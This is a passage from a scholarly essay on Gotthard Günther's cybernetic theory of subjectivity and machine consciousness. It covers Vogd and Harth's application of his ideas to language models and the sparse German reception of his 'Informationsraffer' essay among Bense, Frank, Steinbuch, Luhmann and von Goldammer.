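That choice belongs to the will, which Günther made part of his theory of the subject. In 1971 he published a short version of "Cognition and Volition: A Contribution to a Theory of Subjectivity". It requires a theory of subjectivity to cover willing as well as knowing, a limit that applies directly to the condensing thesis. In the German version, *Erkennen und Wollen*, Günther asks whether cybernetics is a brief correction to existing thought or a sign of a more fundamental change. If cybernetics leaves the opposition between subject and object untouched, he writes, existing methods are enough and his own efforts are superfluous.

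Günther had already explained in his 1963 book why knowing is not enough. He describes reflection as both a quiet picture of the world and a force that moves the person to act. People who only contemplate the world can always doubt whether it exists, but the doubt disappears when they take hold of something and change it. The will produces fantasy when it turns inward and technology when it turns outward. He complains that idealist philosophers had treated the will as a slave who comes and goes at its master's command.

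The term *Informationsraffer* describes only knowing, in which consciousness takes in a great deal of information and keeps a little. Willing works in the opposite direction, expanding a simple decision into many movements. Frank's diagram could accommodate both directions.

Condensing information requires a will, because Günther defines understanding as picking out what is relevant, and what is relevant depends on what someone is trying to do. A doctor who wants to treat a child with measles looks at the fever and the breathing, while a public health officer who wants to stop an outbreak asks which school the child attends and who sat nearby. Both condense the case correctly, but they keep different facts. If a machine condenses information for a purpose that an engineer gave it, then the engineer has supplied the will, and the machine meets at most one of Günther's two requirements, knowing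 but not willing.

### After language models

In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (2023), Vogd and Harth, two sociologists at Witten/Herdecke University, reconsider Günther's machines in the light of modern AI. They reuse the title of his book, which they consider far ahead of its time. They think that machines with a subjective perspective already exist or soon will, and they believe that brain research now makes it possible to think seriously about building Günther's analogies of consciousness. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to test ideas and wording, and describe it as a co-author or colleague.

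One of Vogd and Harth's reasons is close to the condensing thesis. They argue that a computer interprets data because it selects and condenses a mass of detail into a much coarser picture. Their example is Aladdin, the system that the investment company BlackRock uses to manage more than 30,000 portfolios. It picks out what matters and directs people's attention to it. A different method would give a different result from the same data. For example, a program that averages temperatures may report a mild April, while one that looks for extremes reports the frost that killed the apple blossom.

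This is a fair description of what such systems do, but Vogd and Harth stretch the word "interpret" when they apply it even to a program that can process its data in only one way. They reason that a slightly different program would have produced a different result. The same is true of a coffee filter, which lets only some things through and would make different coffee if the paper were finer, yet nobody thinks it interprets the coffee. Pask's distinction applies here too, since a system can select and condense without being conscious of anything.

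Their other reason is that sufficiently complex systems develop peculiarities that nobody can predict or control from outside. People can see into an AI system about as well as into a child who has been asked to tidy their room. Both seem to have a will of their own, so it is natural to credit both with something like subjectivity.

Günther argued in 1963 that a person remains a subject even if an outside observer can regard them as completely determined. On his account, the openness that matters is in the person's relation to themselves. Being unpredictable to others is not necessary for subjectivity, and it is not enough either, since the weather is unpredictable but is not a subject.

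Language models also make his comparison with the Thou harder to apply. They learn from vast amounts of text by people describing their own experiences, so one would expect a model to talk convincingly about an inner life whether or not it had one. But Günther asked what people would say about a machine whose organisation and reflection equalled those of the human body, and a system that only exchanges text does not meet that condition.

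## How German cybernetics received it

Günther's essay seems to have drawn no published reply. In *Tertium Datur*, a study of Günther's metaphysics and logic, Lorenz lists reviews of five of Günther's books and four of his papers, along with about forty works of interpretation and criticism. The list includes no review of the essay, although it does cover reviews of short pieces, such as a 1953 congress lecture. The essay is not named in the titles of the forty or so other works, or in the chapter and section headings of Castella's *Gotthard Günther* (2007), a study of nearly 300 pages. Web searches for the essay's title and for the word *Informationsraffer* found no reply or citation.

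The essay may be cited in the journal's later volumes, in the books of Helmar Frank, Karl Steinbuch or Rudolf Kaehr (the logician who did most to continue Günther's work), or in Rafael Capurro's 1978 history of the concept of information, which has a section on Günther. These still need checking. Only one of the forty works in Lorenz's list appeared in the same journal as the essay. It is Bernhard Mitterauer's 2001 article on Günther and the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch.

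### Bense and Frank

Günther's other work did find readers, some of the first in the circle around the journal. Frank earned his doctorate under Bense with a thesis applying Bense's measures of information to mime, then turned to teaching.

Bense had been writing about Günther since 1949. In *Grundlagenforschung und Existenzbestimmung*, Bense (1960) reviewed Günther's main work, *Idee und Grundriß einer nicht-Aristotelischen Logik* ("Idea and Outline of a Non-Aristotelian Logic", 1959), for the monthly *Merkur*. He thought philosophy in a technical civilisation had to both secure the foundations of the sciences and work out what human existence is. He considered Günther one of very few philosophers who had made progress in combining these tasks.

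His main reason was two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement of logic, whether it is provable. Bense called these results an intellectual catastrophe for philosophers and credited Günther with being the first to face it as a philosopher and look for a way out.

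Bense describes Günther's third value as the way out, above all his reading of three-valued logic as three two-valued logics, one at each of three places. Bense compares this with decimal notation. Just as the same digit in 222 stands for two hundreds, two tens and two ones, the same two-valued logic has a different meaning at each place in Günther's system. Günther called the system *Stellenwertlogik*, or place-value logic.

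Bense's praise was premature. He writes that Gödel showed one can always construct contradictions in a theory. Gödel did not prove this, and if it were true, arithmetic would be worthless. A third truth value does not remove the real difficulty. One could assign "undetermined" to every statement that a theory leaves undecided, but no mechanical procedure could identify all those statements. Bense expected Günther to apply his logic to these problems in a second volume and predicted that it would be a sensation, but the volume never appeared.

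In his 1980 afterword, Bense gives a different reason. He borrows the American philosopher Charles Peirce's contrast between "seminary" and "laboratory" philosophy, and says that Günther had moved from the first to the second. He also admired Günther's use of information theory in 1960. In engineering, noise is interference that changes a signal on its way. Günther suggested that noise could also occur between the layers of reflection in a single mind, when a statement's meaning is so unclear that a third value is needed between true and false. Bense wanted researchers who study signs to take up this idea.

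That is as close as Bense came to the essay's subject. In the afterword he names a dozen of Günther's writings, four of them from 1967 to 1971, but not the essay. He was writing for Günther's own collection and could be expected to be generous, so the omission is better evidence than the praise.

Frank had a more practical interest in consciousness. In his cybernetic theory of education, teacher and pupil form a feedback loop. The teacher, or a teaching machine, presents something, the pupil responds, and the response determines the next step. Measurements of memory are directly useful here. If long-term memory takes in less than one bit per second, for example, a lesson with 1,800 bits of new material needs more than half an hour.

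Agis published both Günther's *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* and Frank's book on the cybernetic foundations of education, which came out in 1962, a year before the second edition of Günther's book. This suggests that they shared some readers, though not that they agreed. Frank certainly knew Günther's logic, because he reviewed *Idee und Grundriß* in the *Zeitschrift für philosophische Forschung* in 1963. His review came about six years before the essay, so we can't infer from it what he thought of the essay's thesis.

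### Steinbuch and the Alpbach conference

Karl Steinbuch, an engineer at Karlsruhe, wrote *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Human"), first published in 1961. He held that the mental functions we observe consist of taking in, processing, storing and giving out information, and that explaining them requires no assumptions beyond ordinary physics. The book's twelve-page chapter on consciousness comes between a chapter on how people take in information and one on automata in space.

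Steinbuch had also built a machine that learned, the *Lernmatrix* (learning matrix). It is a grid of wires. The vertical wires stand for features of a pattern, such as whether a particular cell is black, and the horizontal wires stand for meanings, such as the letters of the alphabet. During training, someone presents a pattern with its meaning, and the connection becomes stronger wherever an active vertical wire crosses the active horizontal one. When the machine later receives only a pattern, each horizontal wire adds up the signals it receives through its connections, and the wire with the highest total gives the answer.

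Steinbuch's learning matrix condenses information in a simple way by turning many features into one name. He could have accepted that consciousness condenses information without changing his theory. He and Günther disagreed about what to conclude from such machines. Steinbuch took every mental function that engineers reproduced as another reason to think that the mind is physical, while Günther concluded that the function had never belonged to the subject.

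Steinbuch's position has an advantage over Günther's because someone could refute it by finding a mental function that physics cannot explain. No machine could count against Günther, because he reassigns whatever a machine achieves to the middle component, information. But Steinbuch's theory covers only functions. It may explain how a person recognises a red letter, but it does not explain why seeing red feels like anything, which Günther wanted to keep for the "I".

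Steinbuch was impatient with people he thought were oblivious to computing. According to the editors of the online edition of *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* (Günther, 2016), Steinbuch called them *Hinterweltler*, Nietzsche's word for believers in another world behind this one. Günther must have been hard to classify, because he welcomed thinking machines as warmly as any engineer but continued to write about the soul.

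In the summer of 1967, cyberneticists met at Alpbach in Tyrol. The first group of papers dealt with logic and linguistics. Consciousness came up in the second group, on cybernetics and the individual sciences, where Adolf Vukovich spoke on freedom, consciousness and automata from a psychological standpoint, and Steinbuch presented a hypothetical cognitive system. Günther could agree that consciousness and automata belong in one discussion, but he would have moved it to the first group because he thought the existing logic could not describe a subject at all. A psychologist who models consciousness as a process seen from outside doesn't need a new logic, but on Günther's view describes only a Thou.

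The people at Alpbach had at least heard of Günther. Simon Moser, who gave the introductory paper there, published a survey of the philosophical debate about cybernetics in the same year, and Lorenz counts it among the works that discuss Günther.

### Kaehr, Luhmann and von Goldammer

Günther's closest readers came later and were mainly interested in his logic. In the early 1970s Kaehr held seminars on it in Berlin, which led to Günther lecturing regularly at the city's Free University and Technical University. Kaehr also wrote an appendix on formalising dialectical logic for the second edition of *Idee und Grundriß* in 1978. Another group, formed around an institute in Klagenfurt, Austria, published an introduction to Günther in 1996 under the pseudonym Kurt Klagenfurt, in imitation of the French mathematicians who wrote together as Nicolas Bourbaki.

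The sociologist Niklas Luhmann brought Günther's vocabulary to far more people. Luhmann described modern society as a set of systems, each with its own two-valued distinction. Courts distinguish legal from illegal, science true from false, and the economy paying from not paying. No system can judge on behalf of all the others. Luhmann called such a society polycontextural, Günther's word for a world with many logical standpoints. He also used Günther's idea that one can refuse a choice as well as make it. A court deciding whether a contract is legal sets aside the question of whether it is profitable, without denying that it is.

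Castella objects that Luhmann's systems remain within Aristotelian logic, because each works only by sorting everything into one of two values. This is correct, but Günther's place-value logic is also made up of two-valued logics. The more important difference is that Günther wanted exact rules for moving from one of these logics to another, while Luhmann adopted the idea of many standpoints without the calculus.

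Eberhard von Goldammer defends the calculus itself. His *Welches Wissen?* (2012), published in the same journal as Günther's essay more than forty years later, explains it using a tomato as an example. The statement "The tomato is red or it is not red" is always true, and both halves are about colour. Whether the tomato is ripe is another theme. Von Goldammer argues that ordinary logic handles one such theme at a time and has no operations for connecting several. Because a conventional computer works step by step, he thinks it cannot model a decision, in which each theme may change how one looks at the others. He asks how the results for the last theme could affect the computer's handling of the first.

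After assessing ripeness, the computer can return to colour with the earlier result in memory, and it can repeat this as often as necessary. Von Goldammer also writes that artificial neural networks are little more than adaptive data filters, and that computers could not yet interpret a text by their own effort. Language models are neural networks that run on conventional computers, and they now interpret texts routinely. If he replied that they still don't do it by their own effort, he would need a test for that.

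### Why there were so few readers

The best-documented explanation is that Günther was hard to understand. Von Foerster, his director in Urbana, told Lorenz about a lecture on time that Günther gave at a conference of the New York Academy of Sciences. Nobody understood it, so people asked von Foerster what it had been about, and he managed to explain it in terms of inverse functions, which lead back from a result to the operation that produced it. Some of the audience had thought that Günther's term "kenogrammatics", from the Greek for "empty", had to do with dogs, because the Greek for "dog" is *kyon*. Von Foerster liked Günther's ideas and found people to do his calculations, but said that he had never been able to use Günther's formal methods in his own work.

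Lorenz, who wrote a book on Günther, complains that Günther jumps about in his arguments and borrows pieces of other theories without properly introducing them. Even von Goldammer, who blames the scientific mainstream for much of the neglect of Günther's work, says the few people who wrote about him mostly misunderstood his basic terms.

The history of *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* also suggests that German readers were willing to read Günther on machines and consciousness when he wrote for them. Kronthaler (2014) reports in *Anmerkungen zu »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen« und zu seinem Autor Gotthard Günther* that the book requires no special knowledge and started a lively discussion in both West and East. Agis published 3,000 copies in 1957 and another 2,000 in 1963. The third edition, of 1,075 copies, appeared only in 2002, and Kronthaler attributes it to its editors' enthusiasm rather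 than to demand.

The evidence about Hegel's effect on the reception is mixed. Hegel's vocabulary probably put off engineers, but it should have attracted philosophers in Germany. Lorenz, who read Günther's letters, says Günther hoped Hegel scholars would connect his logic with the history of philosophy. After his return, Günther complained bitterly to the East German philosopher Manfred Buhr that academic philosophers in West Germany ignored him. They had not always ignored him, since *Hegel-Studien*, the main German periodical for work on Hegel, published a long paper of his in a supplement in 1962 and a response by the logician Paul Lorenzen two years later.

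This also weakens the charge that people silenced him on purpose. Bense complained in 1980 of *Totschweigen*, killing something by not talking about it, and von Goldammer repeats the charge. Castella goes further, saying that the guardians of the discipline blocked Günther's publications, but he cites Foucault's general theory of how institutions exclude speakers rather than a particular rejected paper. Six reviews of *Idee und Grundriß* appeared within four years of its publication, a respectable number for a difficult book by an author living abroad.

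The decline of cybernetics came too late to explain why nobody answered the essay at the time, since the field was still fashionable in Germany in the late 1960s. Kronthaler describes how it later broke up into separate disciplines and became a subject for historians. Müller (2008) notes in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik* that by 2008 conferences and exhibitions in Urbana, Berlin and Vienna were marking its anniversaries. The decline does help explain why the essay was not taken up later, since an engineer trained in the 1980s had little reason to look through old volumes of a cybernetics journal.

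The essay's reception also has a simpler explanation. Günther reprinted the critique of Habermas, so anyone who wanted to discuss consciousness as an *Informationsraffer* could cite that without consulting the journal.
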